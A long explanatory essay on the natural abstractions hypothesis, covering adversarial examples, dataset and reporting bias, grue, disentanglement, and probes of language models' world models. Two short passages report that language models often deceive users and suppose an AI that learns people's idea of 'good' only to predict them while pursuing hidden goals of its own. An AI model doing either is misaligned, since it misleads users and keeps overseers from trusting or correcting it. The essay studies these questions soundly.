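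These figures come from 100 test images per dataset and correct an earlier version of the evaluation, in which a bug allowed changes ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues concluded that changes people can interpret are not a reliable sign of robustness. Their attack made some changes that were easy to interpret, such as turning a cat into a dog, and others that looked like noise.

So the evidence that multi-resolution training narrows the gap is weaker than the post suggests. The training seems to make some of the network's errors more like ones a person could make, but a thorough search still finds errors for most pictures. The meaningful changes may come partly from the search method. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also got recognisable pictures from networks that others had trained in the ordinary way, by building each change from pieces at several resolutions. This changed the search but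 not the networks' concepts.

The divergence is well established, and it's a problem for the idea of a discrete set as well. A network whose "apple" matches the human concept on nearly every photograph, but not under optimisation, appears to have learned the kind of near miss that discreteness rules out. A defender can say that the network isn't capable enough to have learned the natural concept. If so, the gap should close as networks improve, even without specific training to resist attacks.

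### Universal pressures and measures of similarity

A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* questioned whether its hypothesis differs much from Wentworth's. The commenter argued that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to save time and memory, and that nearly every learner faces both. If those two are enough for convergence, then "similar pressures" excludes hardly any minds, and the supposedly weaker hypothesis is about as strong as the original. If convergence needs further shared pressures, the commenter said, the new hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting. Another reader compared concepts to wings, which evolved separately several times because physical laws limit the ways to fly. On this view, the convergence and the laws are part of the same phenomenon.

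This reply works for the gas but not for the grid, where an observer's goal determines which pixels it can safely forget. The classifiers are an intermediate case. People and networks both have limited resources and both do well on ordinary pictures, yet they still formed different concepts. But a classifier has to predict only the labels of still pictures, so the example doesn't show that their concepts would differ as much if the networks had to predict a wider range of things.

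A third commenter proposed testing whether two learners generalise in the same way by training one on labels supplied by the other, then checking whether they agree on new cases. Many rules fit any set of labelled examples, and each further yes-or-no example rules out about half of them. A rule chosen at random from those that fit would therefore agree on twenty new cases about once in a million tries. To test for the kind of divergence seen in classifiers, some of the new cases would have to come from a search for disagreements.

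Others disagreed about whether natural abstractions require an objectively correct measure of similarity. If concepts are clusters of similar things, the clusters depend on how we measure similarity. A very dark red and a very dark blue are close if we compare the amounts of red, green and blue light, but far apart if we compare hues. One commenter argued that Wentworth's hypothesis therefore needs an objectively correct measure, whereas the Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis needs only learners whose measures happen to be alike.

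A defender of natural abstractions replied that information theory avoids the problem because it doesn't use distances. In the defender's example, a scatter of dots is drawn from two overlapping bell curves, then stretched and twisted until no clusters are visible. The shortest description of the dots still has each dot coming from one of two sources, so the concept of a source remains after the distortion.

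The defender is right that distance isn't needed. The mutual information between two parts of a system stays the same if we reversibly relabel the states of either part, so natural latents don't depend on a scale of similarity. But they do depend on what the parts are, as in the clinic's table of patients and tests. The example of the dots also relies on a preference for short descriptions. We can split one scatter into two sources in endless ways, and we can identify the intended split only by assuming that the sources have simple shapes. The critic can therefore still ask who decides what the parts are and what counts as simple.

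### "Good" under the five proposals

Moral concepts matter more to most people than snow or apples, and the proposals differ more sharply on them. In *Dialogue*, published in early 2026, the AI safety researchers davidad and Gabriel Alfour debated whether "good" is a natural abstraction. Davidad thinks that at some point between GPT-4 (2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the leading language models went from merely reflecting human values to grasping what it means to be good. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become strategically capable is to learn practically all human concepts and make them more coherent. In Ivan Vendrov's summary of davidad's position, current systems that improved themselves would also become morally better.

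Alfour replied that neither humans nor language models have discovered such an abstraction. He thinks moral reasoning works close to everyday experience but fails badly beyond it. Anyone who had discovered what "good" means should be able to say which constitutions are strictly better than others, or what someone with power over everybody else ought to do.

If the discrete-set proposal is right about "good", cultures choose from a limited set of moral outlooks with gaps between them. One participant in the wider debate accepted that the hypothesis might identify a set of possible norms, but said that people couldn't use it to choose among them. Another thought that there were infinitely many valid moralities, in which case even Maxwell's useful abstraction hypothesis fails. Trade-offs seem to support this second view, since people can give up any amount of liberty for safety, with no obvious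 gap between one balance and the next.

The result of averaging depends on who is included. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that human morality is an adaptation to being an intelligent primate that cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Intelligent insects that lived in colonies of close relatives might have no use for it. Averaging over human cultures might therefore produce a recognisable concept of "good", but might not if many such insects were included. If dependence is graded, a species slightly more solitary than ours should have a slightly different concept of "good", and the insects a very different one.

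Davidad's position is closest to the proposal that abstractions can be objective without being widely adopted. He believes that most people haven't yet grasped the natural abstraction of "good", although some wisdom traditions get close. On this view, disagreement about what is good isn't evidence against the abstraction. For example, davidad said that abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight, and Alfour objected. If the question has an objective answer, at least one of them is mistaken. Davidad also agrees that language models often deceive their users, but replies that they have the concept of "good" and don't reliably act on it.

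That makes his claim about the models hard to test. He thinks question-and-answer benchmarks can't measure whether a model has grasped "good", and that people with more than a thousand hours of experience with language models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. Alfour doubts this method because he thinks models amplify traits of the person talking to them, so someone with firm moral views may find them confirmed.

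The Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis predicts that models trained on human writing will share people's concept of "good" in ordinary cases, but not how far the agreement extends. The post discusses Claude Opus 3, a 2024 model whose behaviour has led some people to think that training can find a general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural in the strong sense, giving AI systems more responsibility is less dangerous. If it's only convergent under narrow conditions, the model's version may diverge from the human one when further training or a powerful system optimises hard for it, as image classifiers' concept of "apple" does. The post leaves open which is true.

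The commenter who stressed universal pressures doubts that "good" is a natural abstraction for minds in general, but thinks it might be one for any mind that has to predict people. Similarly, System A has no use for the concept of a rim until it shares a grid with System B. An AI could learn what people mean by "good" just to predict them and still pursue its own goals, as System A still plays for its own score.

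## Whether a dataset can represent the world without bias

The theory of natural latents is about the probability of every combination of events in the world. AI systems learn instead from datasets that people have collected, measured, described and sorted into categories. Each of those steps can introduce bias, a systematic difference between the dataset and the world. Two systems trained on the same biased dataset may agree about something that isn't true outside it. Dataset bias is different from inductive bias, which a learner would need even with a perfect dataset.

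### Four kinds of bias

| Kind of bias | Example | Knowledge that would correct it | Case with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling: which things get into the dataset | Roadside cameras photograph foxes more often than badgers | The chance of photographing each kind of animal | Some animals never go near a road |
| Measurement: what instruments record | A thermometer reads two degrees too high | A reading of something whose temperature is already certain | The instrument merges different cases, as a black-and-white camera merges colours |
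| Reporting: what people choose to mention | Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow | How often people mention each colour when they see it | Nobody ever mentions the thing |
| Categories: the terms people use to record data | Old death registers list several wasting diseases as "consumption" | More detailed records, or preserved tissue | Only the register survives |

Sampling bias can be corrected with simple arithmetic. If each fox has a 20% chance of being photographed and each badger has a 5% chance, then photographs of 40 foxes and 20 badgers suggest that the area has about 200 foxes and 400 badgers. Random measurement errors can also be corrected for when estimating an overall share, even if nobody can tell which readings were wrong. Suppose a sensor tells hot boxes from cold ones with 90% accuracy and reads "hot" for 58% of a large batch. The true share of hot boxes is 60%,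 since 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. Both corrections depend on knowing how the data was collected, which the dataset itself usually doesn't record.

A sample is also unbiased only with respect to some population. Farmers pick bananas green and most people eat them yellow, so the share of green ones depends on whether we count bananas on ships or in kitchens. There is no obvious way to count the world as a whole, so an unbiased sample of it has no definite meaning until somebody decides what to count. Cubic metres picked at random from the universe, for example, would nearly all contain almost empty space between galaxies, and a system trained on them would get no data about trees.

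Bias in categories is harder to define. A count of foxes can be wrong, but a register that files whales under "fish" can still describe each whale accurately. It is biased only if some other set of categories is better, as the natural abstractions hypothesis claims and its critics dispute. Users can merge detailed categories later, but splitting a broad one requires information that the register doesn't contain.

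### The colour of bananas

Reporting bias matters most for systems that learn from text. Suppose 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and writers mention the colour of 5% of the yellow bananas they write about and 60% of the green ones. Out of 1,000 bananas, they describe 45 as yellow and 60 as green, so "green" makes up 57% of the colour words although only 10% of the bananas are green.

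Someone who knows the mention rates can undo this by dividing each count by its rate, which gives 45 ÷ 0.05 = 900 yellow and 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 green. The ratio of the rates is enough to recover the true odds. Writers are twelve times as likely to mention green as yellow, so dividing the green-to-yellow odds in the text, 60 to 45, by twelve gives the true odds of 1 to 9.

If we don't know the mention rates, the counts are consistent with very different worlds. Each row of this table would produce the same 60 mentions of green, 45 of yellow, and 895 bananas with no colour given.

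| True share of green bananas | Chance that a writer mentions green | Chance that a writer mentions yellow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% |
| 50% | 12% | 9% |
| 57% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 45% |

If the writers are truthful, at least 60 of the bananas are green and at least 45 are yellow. These counts only narrow the share of green bananas to between 6% and 95.5%. More text of the same kind doesn't help, because it gives a more precise estimate of the share of colour words that are "green", not of the share of bananas that are green. A hundred colour words would put the share of "green" at 57%, give or take about 10 percentage points, and a million would reduce that margin to 0.1 points.

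Real text contains more than these counts. A writer may say that most bananas are yellow, that a car is banana-yellow, or that the bananas were still green and so not ready to eat. Such sentences provide some of the missing knowledge about what writers take for granted. To use them, a reader has to work out which ones describe the usual case, which requires more than counting.

### Reporting bias in real text

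In some cases we know the true ratio of two things, so we can see how far text departs from it. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition*, used word counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 17 times as often as "exhaled", and "inhaled" appeared almost six times as often as "exhaled", though people inhale and exhale equally often. "Liver" appeared 14 times as often as "gallbladder", though nearly everyone is born with one of each.

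In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. They therefore leave out what the listener can already assume. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find natural abstractions in text, because writers can expect readers to know facts that people can learn from many different places, and so have little reason to state them.

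Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) measured the effect for colour in *The World of an Octopus*. They asked people to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with counts from Google Books, where "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". As Grice's account would predict, writers put a colour word directly before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, but before 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. For objects with one typical colour, the most common colour word in the books matched the most common colour in the ratings only 44% of the time.

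The ratings aren't a perfect record of the world either. The average rating for lemons is 73% yellow, but hardly anyone thinks that more than a quarter of lemons are some other colour. Paik and colleagues considered counting colours in photographs instead, but decided against it because lighting varies and pixel values don't correspond neatly to the colours people see. They therefore used human judgement, expressed in the basic colour terms of English, as their standard of truth.

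The language models they tested did no better than the word counts, and they concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone. Results from larger models soon weakened that conclusion. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave models five worked examples and then asked for the typical colour of each object. For objects with one typical colour, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM were right 82% and 81% of the time. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its answers moved closer to human ratings and slightly further from the word counts.

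This is consistent with the banana calculation, which covers only what one can learn from counts. The counts in these studies include only colour words within a word or two of the object, whereas a large model can use whole passages. Liu and colleagues noted that the models may have memorised longer passages that give the typical colour, or learned that writers use "most" for the usual case. Their models are also several generations old.

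Even if a model has learned the usual colour, its probabilities may be misleading. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, distinguish three tasks that researchers often treat as one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model completing the sentence "The coin landed on" should match how often people write "heads" there, which may be more than 60% of the time. A model guessing the result should always say "heads", because it will then be right 60% of the time, compared with 52% if it mixed its guesses 60–40. Only a model stating the probability should answer 60%. Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking for the probability outright instead of inferring it from how likely the model is to produce each word. They concede that models often state inaccurate probabilities, but they think further training can fix this.

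They also distinguish what people believe from what is true. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10% said that the Earth was flat. A dataset could represent those opinions perfectly, but it would be a poor guide to the Earth's shape for anyone who treated each opinion as an observation.

Captions leave out even more than books do. A caption is much more likely to read "at the game today!" than to state that 37 people are standing behind a field. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched about two billion captioned web images for four kinds of information, then checked samples by hand. They estimated that 0.1% of captions describe where one thing is relative to another, 0.1% mention something that is absent, 0.2% relate the picture to an earlier or later event, and 1.7% give a count. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

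Kamath and colleagues tested 32 models that match images to captions. More data and computing power didn't improve performance on questions about position or time, but helped slightly with absence and somewhat more with counting. Changing the instructions given to caption writers had a much larger effect on the data. Under a standard image collection's instructions, 2 captions in 100 mentioned something absent and 2 mentioned an earlier or later event. Those numbers rose to 52 and 44 when the instructions asked for such details.

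It is less clear how much the models would gain from better captions. Kamath and colleagues gave one model extra training on about 26,000 existing examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data instead raised it to 50.7%. Some of the newest systems in the study, from 2024, already answered more than 95% of the questions about position correctly. Their makers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether they corrected the bias or compensated for it in some other way.

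### Structure that comes from selection

A biased dataset can also contain relationships that don't exist in the world. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and keeps the result only if it contains a 1. The tosses are independent, so they share no information. But each kept result is equally likely to be 01, 10 or 11. If the first digit is 0, the second must be 1, and if the first is 1, the second could be either. In the dataset, the digits therefore share about 0.25 bits of information.

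A restaurant guide that lists places with good food or a good view would have the same problem. Every listed restaurant with a poor view would have good food, so a reader might conclude that a poor view makes chefs work harder. Knowing the guide's rule isn't enough to correct this, because the reader can infer from it that restaurants with bad food and poor views are missing, but not how many. In the coin example, a count of the discarded results would show whether the coins are independent. One discarded 00 for every three results kept would mean that they are, while ten would mean that they tend to match.

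Selection can even create a natural latent. If we keep only the pairs of tosses that match, the two digits share a full bit of information. We can learn their common value from either digit, and once we know it, neither digit gives us any more information about the other. The common value is therefore an exact natural latent of the dataset. The translation theorem guarantees that any two learners who predict the dataset perfectly and explain all of the dependence in it will both have this concept, even though the dependence comes only from discarding the mismatched pairs.

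A dataset can also hide a correlation that exists in the world. The two sensors on a box of gas share information only because the box may be either hot or cold. If a dataset contains only hot boxes, their readings share no information, and a learner would have no use for the concept of temperature.

### What redundancy protects

Since each part of a system is enough to determine a natural latent, we should still be able to determine the latent when a good deal of the data is damaged. This is certainly true when parts are missing. A photograph of half a gear still shows what colour the gear is, and a torn page still shows what language a book is in.

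Missing or over-represented cases are more complicated. In the earlier example, a coin decides whether Alice and Bob both get ordinary dice or dice numbered 7 to 12. Either person's roll reveals which kind they have, and this stays true in every game that remains after others are removed from the record. An exactly redundant latent therefore stays redundant under any selection, as long as both kinds of dice still appear.

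Mediation is easier to break, and whether it still holds after selection depends on what the selection rule is based on. If someone keeps nine games with high dice for every game with ordinary dice, the rolls are still independent once we know the kind of dice. The same is true if they drop every game in which Alice rolls an odd number, or a random half of the games in which Bob rolls high. In general, mediation still holds if the chance of keeping a case is a product of separate factors for the latent and for each part. Given the latent, the joint probability of the two parts is a product of one term for each part, and it remains so after we multiply each term by its own factor.

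This partly answers the worry that nobody knows how to count the things in the world. Two datasets may contain trees and rocks in very different proportions, but if both include some of each, and selection depends only on whether something is a tree or a rock, then "tree" can be an exact natural latent either in both datasets or in neither.

Selecting data by a rule that compares the parts can change which concepts are natural latents. Suppose a dataset keeps only the games in which the two rolls add up to 7 or 19. Each roll still reveals the kind of dice, but it also reveals the other roll exactly. Once the kind of dice is known, the rolls still share 2.58 bits of information, so the kind of dice is no longer a natural latent. The full pair of rolls is now a natural latent instead. Learners can still work out the kind of dice from the pair, but they'd have no particular reason to single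 it out.

Most real latents are only approximately redundant, and selecting which data to keep can remove that redundancy entirely. If each sensor on the gas box is right 99% of the time, the two disagree about 2% of the time, and an engineer who investigates faults might save only those readings. In every saved case one sensor is right and the other is wrong, so neither reading gives any information about whether the box is hot. People who report what is surprising filter their observations in much the same way.

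Redundancy can also mislead a learner when the data share an error. If every photograph in a collection comes from a camera with a yellow tint, the tint appears in every patch of every picture, just as a testing machine's calibration affects every patient's result at the clinic. A learner would find the tint in more places than almost anything in the scenes themselves, so it couldn't use redundancy alone to tell whether a property belongs to the things in the pictures or to the camera.

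### What unbiased data would leave open

Even with all of these biases removed, the data would not determine which concepts a learner should form. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, such as 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about the color of emeralds first examined in 2050.

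More emeralds would not decide between the green and grue hypotheses. If a learner starts out believing that the green hypothesis is a thousand times as likely as the grue one, it will still believe that after a million emeralds, because both hypotheses predicted every one of them. Goodman argued that "grue" is more complicated than "green" only relative to the language one starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", an object is green if it is grue and examined before 2050, or bleen and not examined before then, so "green" is the word whose definition needs a date. Goodman's solution was that people should rely on the terms they have used successfully in past predictions. This explains human practice better than it explains why a different kind of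 mind would agree.

The mathematics of natural latents doesn't solve this problem by itself. In any dataset that ends before 2050, "green" and "grue" divide the emeralds in the same way, so they are the same latent. Wentworth's emphasis on locality helps, because a device that detects green needs only the light from the stone, while one that detects grue also needs a record of when somebody first examined it. But locality is an assumption about how the world works, and a learner has to start with it.

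The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalise the point. Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to each of eight cases, and all 256 possible rules are equally likely. A learner sees the correct answers for six cases. Four rules still fit, one for each possible pair of answers to the other two. Every method of guessing will therefore get one of those two right on average, even one that always guesses the opposite of what the pattern suggests. Wolpert proved that, averaged equally over all possible rules, no learning method beats any other on cases it hasn't seen.

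Real learners do much better than this because the world isn't a random choice from all possible rules, most of which have no pattern. The theorem is therefore consistent with learning being possible and some methods working better than others in practice, but it implies that any successful learner, like the baby learning "apple", must have an inductive bias that suits its surroundings. Two learners with different biases can learn from the same flawless dataset and still disagree about everything outside it.

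Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that, without further assumptions, a network cannot discover the separate factors behind unlabelled pictures, such as an object's size, position and colour, even with unlimited data. Many researchers had hoped that unlabelled pictures alone would be enough.

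A simple case shows why. Let pictures of a ball vary in size, s, and brightness, b, which are independent and both follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a suitable scale. Now define

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

These mixtures, u and v, are also independent, and both follow the same bell curve. The size s and brightness b can be calculated from u and v, so u and v are enough to reproduce every picture. A model that represents size and brightness therefore predicts the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as a model that represents the two mixtures. For independent factors that follow other smooth curves, the proof stretches each one into a bell curve, mixes them, and then reverses the stretching. There are infinitely many ways to choose the mixture.

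Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. How well a model separated the factors depended more on its settings and random starting point than on the method. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

This result doesn't conflict with the translation theorem, which identifies a latent only up to relabelling. The pairs (s, b) and (u, v) contain the same information, so they are the same when each is treated as a single latent. To separate size from brightness, a learner needs an inductive bias that the pictures don't supply. One source is a choice of which parts of the picture to compare. If the ball's outline and its shadow both reveal its size but not its brightness, then size is redundant across those two parts, but neither of the mixtures u and v is. Locatello and colleagues later showed that a learner can also use pairs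 of pictures, if it assumes that only a few factors change from one picture to the next. If a lamp dims between two photographs of the same ball, the brightness changes and the size doesn't, but both mixtures change, so the learner can tell the factors from the mixtures.

### Pooling every dataset

Some critics of the hypothesis argue that even a pool of all existing datasets would contain only the world as humans measure it. They accept that combining photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures gives a broader view than any one of them. But ordinary cameras record the narrow band of light people can see, microphones record the sounds people can hear, and engineers chose the satellites' resolution and where to point them. Doctors sort scans by the diagnoses that human medicine recognises. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to find a particle their theory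 had already predicted, and people then decided which of the results to keep.

These critics expect systems trained on such data to converge on the concepts that suit human-scale, human-made records. They think systems trained only on quantum simulations or on the distribution of galaxies might settle on others. They also point out how hard it is to join theories from different scales, such as the ray and wave descriptions at a caustic, and doubt that adding more kinds of data would produce a single set of concepts.

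The critics are right about how people make datasets, but people only partly control a measurement. Someone who chooses where to point an instrument still can't choose what it detects. In the early 1930s, the engineer Karl Jansky was looking for the source of static on transatlantic radio calls when he picked up radio waves from the Milky Way. Physicists found the predicted Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, but they have not found the supersymmetric particles that many of them also expected. Instruments can also detect what people can't see, as Herschel's thermometer did with infrared. Somebody has to turn the result into a number or a picture that people can use, but that doesn't make the radio waves a human invention.

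Pooling also reduces errors, provided they are independent. Suppose a hundred datasets each estimate some quantity with a random error of about 10 units, and all of them are also 5 units too high for a shared reason. Averaging them reduces the random error to about 1 unit, and averaging ten thousand would reduce it to 0.1, but the shared error would still be 5. The physicist Jean Perrin relied on independence in *Les Atomes* (1913), where he compared more than a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a mole, drawn from phenomena as different as the jiggling of grains in water, the blue of the sky and the decay of radium. Nearly all lay between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³, close to the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³. It's hard to think of a human habit that would have pushed all those measurements towards the same wrong answer.

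The value of pooling sources depends on which errors they share. Measurement errors are the most likely to differ, because a microscope and a radio telescope go wrong in different ways. Sampling errors differ somewhat, but no combination of sources covers places nobody has been able to observe. Reporting habits seem to be much more widely shared. Kamath and colleagues tested a model whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. It scored 27% on questions about position, while a similar model trained only on captions written in English scored 31% and guessing would have scored 25%. They took this as evidence that speakers of all languages leave out the same things, but the test is weak because both scores are so close to chance.

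Using separate teams does least to reduce bias from categories, because the teams often use the same ones. Astronomers on every continent label their observations "star" and "galaxy", and a system that learns to predict those labels will learn the categories whether or not they are natural. Researchers could avoid this problem by training separate systems on raw, unlabelled readings from instruments that work in different ways, such as optical and radio telescopes, and checking whether each system forms a concept that picks out the same objects. If they all did, captions and labels could not explain the agreement, and the remaining human influence would be the choice of where to point the telescopes and how to build the systems.

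## What language models learn about the world from text

A language model learns from data that people have already put into words. During training, it receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text, so a perfect next-token predictor could compute exactly how likely people are to write any text. What people write depends on facts about the world, such as that objects stay where people leave them and that causes come before effects, so a model could in principle learn these facts without being told them.

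### What prediction rewards

Suppose Anna, a character in a story, has a red drawer and a blue one. She puts her keys in the red drawer, and 500 words later the story names the drawer she opens to get them. A model that has kept track of the keys can predict the colour, while one that hasn't has 1 bit of uncertainty. If a passage like this comes up once every thousand words, tracking objects lowers the model's prediction loss by an average of 0.001 bits per word.

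Suppose that in 90% of such stories the right colour is the last one mentioned. A model that predicts the last colour has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so learning to track objects would save less than half as much. Predicting the last colour is a shortcut, a rule that predicts well on the training data without representing the fact that makes the predictions correct. If the shortcut always worked in training, learning to track objects would not improve the model's predictions there.

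Training on text can also lead a model with limited capacity to store something like a map. A hundred towns have 4,950 distances between them, and news reports, timetables and travel writing mention many of these. Memorising them all would take 4,950 numbers, but they can be calculated from just 200 coordinates. The distances would, however, fit a mirror image of the map equally well.

Writers mark time with tenses and dates, and causes with words such as "because". *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) describes text as a compressed trace of events and argues that it reliably records cause, sequence, intentions and norms. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* adds that a model trained on sequences of actions and observations may learn what each action does, as a reader could learn what switches do from many sentences about people pressing them and lights coming on.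 But text records causes as writers understand them, so a model trained only on medieval medical texts would learn that bad air causes plague.

Locality is harder to recover. A cup on a table mostly affects the things next to it, but Tokyo and Toronto can appear side by side on a news page. Word order doesn't show which things are close together in the world, so the model has to work this out from what the sentences mean. Reporting bias makes that harder, because writers rarely mention obvious facts, such as that a cup can't fall off a table in another room.

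The earlier theorem about bottlenecks gives a more general reason to expect some of this knowledge. Either half of a novel usually reveals where it is set. If a system condensed the first half into notes and predicted the second half from them as well as possible, the notes would have to contain enough information to identify the setting. But real models aren't optimal predictors, and nearly all are transformers, a type of network that can use its record of every earlier token when it makes a prediction, so they have less need to condense what came before.

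A system can also predict well while knowing almost nothing. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Detecting the model's ignorance requires testing it on long sequences of moves that overfill a column from one position but not from another. The smallest summary of a position that predicts the whole rest of the game must record how full each column is, while a summary that predicts only the next legal move needs to record only which columns are full.

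### Whether text can give a model meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of text can't learn meaning, which they defined as a relation between words and something outside language. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the people itself. It handles small talk well. But when the person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

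This argument includes a prediction about what such a system can do, and that prediction has held up poorly. Current language models, which were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, give sensible advice about bears. The rest of the argument is about what counts as meaning, and good answers don't settle that question. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts the debate into five positions.

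| What a model can get from text | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Patterns among words, but no meaning | Models draw sensible inferences about sentences they haven't seen |
| Relations between meanings, such as that a car is a vehicle, but no link to actual cars | Researchers can match the way models organise words with the way other systems organise pictures |
| A link to actual cars, because the model's concepts are organised as the things are | Similar organisation may be too easy to find |
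| A link inherited from the people who wrote the text, as a name keeps its bearer when strangers repeat it | A model that had learned only to put capitals after full stops would qualify |
| The inherited link, but only after training on feedback from people | Of two identical models, one could understand and the other not |

Søgaard defends a sixth position that combines the structural and inherited links. He argues that some concepts, such as colours, get their reference mostly from how the model organises them, while proper names get theirs mostly from other speakers.

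He also argues that models must acquire some kind of meaning because they are too small to memorise their training data and therefore have to guess. This doesn't quite follow, because shortcuts save memory too. In his own example, two models both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because people slam doors and the other because it has associated Benny with doors. Only the first would do well with a sentence about somebody else.

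The structural view is the closest to the natural abstractions hypothesis, and it faces an old objection. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that if we can choose any relations we like, we can find any structure in any large enough collection of things. Søgaard replies that we aren't free to choose the relations inside a language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and uses the angles between vectors to make inferences, so it is a real discovery if those angles match the similarities between pictures of the things the words name.

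Structure still leaves some questions open. A model could read that most people write with their right hand, that the heart is slightly to the left, and that east is to the right of someone facing north. These facts would remain consistent if "left" and "right" were swapped everywhere, so they don't determine which side is which. Søgaard calls a match with another representation, such as a collection of pictures, "weak" reference, and distinguishes it from reference to the things themselves.

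The hypothesis requires less of a model than grasping meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. If a person's concept is a function of what the model represents, translation is possible in principle, whether or not philosophers agree that the model understands the word. It is therefore more useful to ask which facts a model represents and whether it uses them.

### Probes and the early experiments

Researchers often train a probe to find out what a model represents. They run the model on many inputs, record its internal activity, and fit a simple formula that predicts some fact, such as the position of a piece on a board, from that activity. They then test the formula on new inputs. If it predicts the fact much better than a probe of an untrained network does, the model has probably learned something about the fact.

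Kenneth Li and colleagues made the method well known in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a small transformer on games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a board and flip the discs they trap. The training data listed only the squares where the players moved, but probes could still recover which squares were black, white or empty. When the team edited the network's activity to change a disc, its predictions changed to match the new board.

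Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) did something similar with ordinary language models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave models the names of places and events and found that a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, could estimate latitude, longitude and date. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews this early work and concludes that models can learn this kind of structure but often fail to track changes over several steps.

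The main weakness of a probe is that a network may contain information it never uses. Suppose a network stores how many blocks a taxi has gone north and how many it has gone east, but its output depends only on the sum of the two. A probe could recover both numbers, making it look as if the network used a map. But if a researcher moved the taxi one block north and one block west inside the network, the output wouldn't change. Edits like those in the Othello experiment are therefore much stronger evidence than probes alone.

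Researchers can also look for the wrong description. Linear probes for "black" and "white" did poorly on the Othello network, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could reliably detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. The two descriptions contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is. The natural latents in the translation theorem are likewise unique only up to relabelling, so a failed probe may mean only that the researcher guessed the wrong labels.

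### A map of Manhattan

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn the layout of a city from directions. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if some streets were slower, and a third on random walks.

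They tested whether the next turn was legal and also computed a compression score. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The compression score measures how consistently a model's predictions follow this rule, with 1 as a perfect score. They also replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones to imitate detours.

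| Training routes | Next turns that are legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression score | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced | Valid trips, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with slower streets | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

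Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of the random-route model's trips. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct trips with random errors added at the model's error rate was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone didn't seem to explain these flaws. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

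They found similar failures in older language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people in three seats when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21.

The conclusion about Manhattan now looks too strong for one of the three models. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the random-route model's internal activity for each intersection and subtracted the overall average. With the resulting patterns, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

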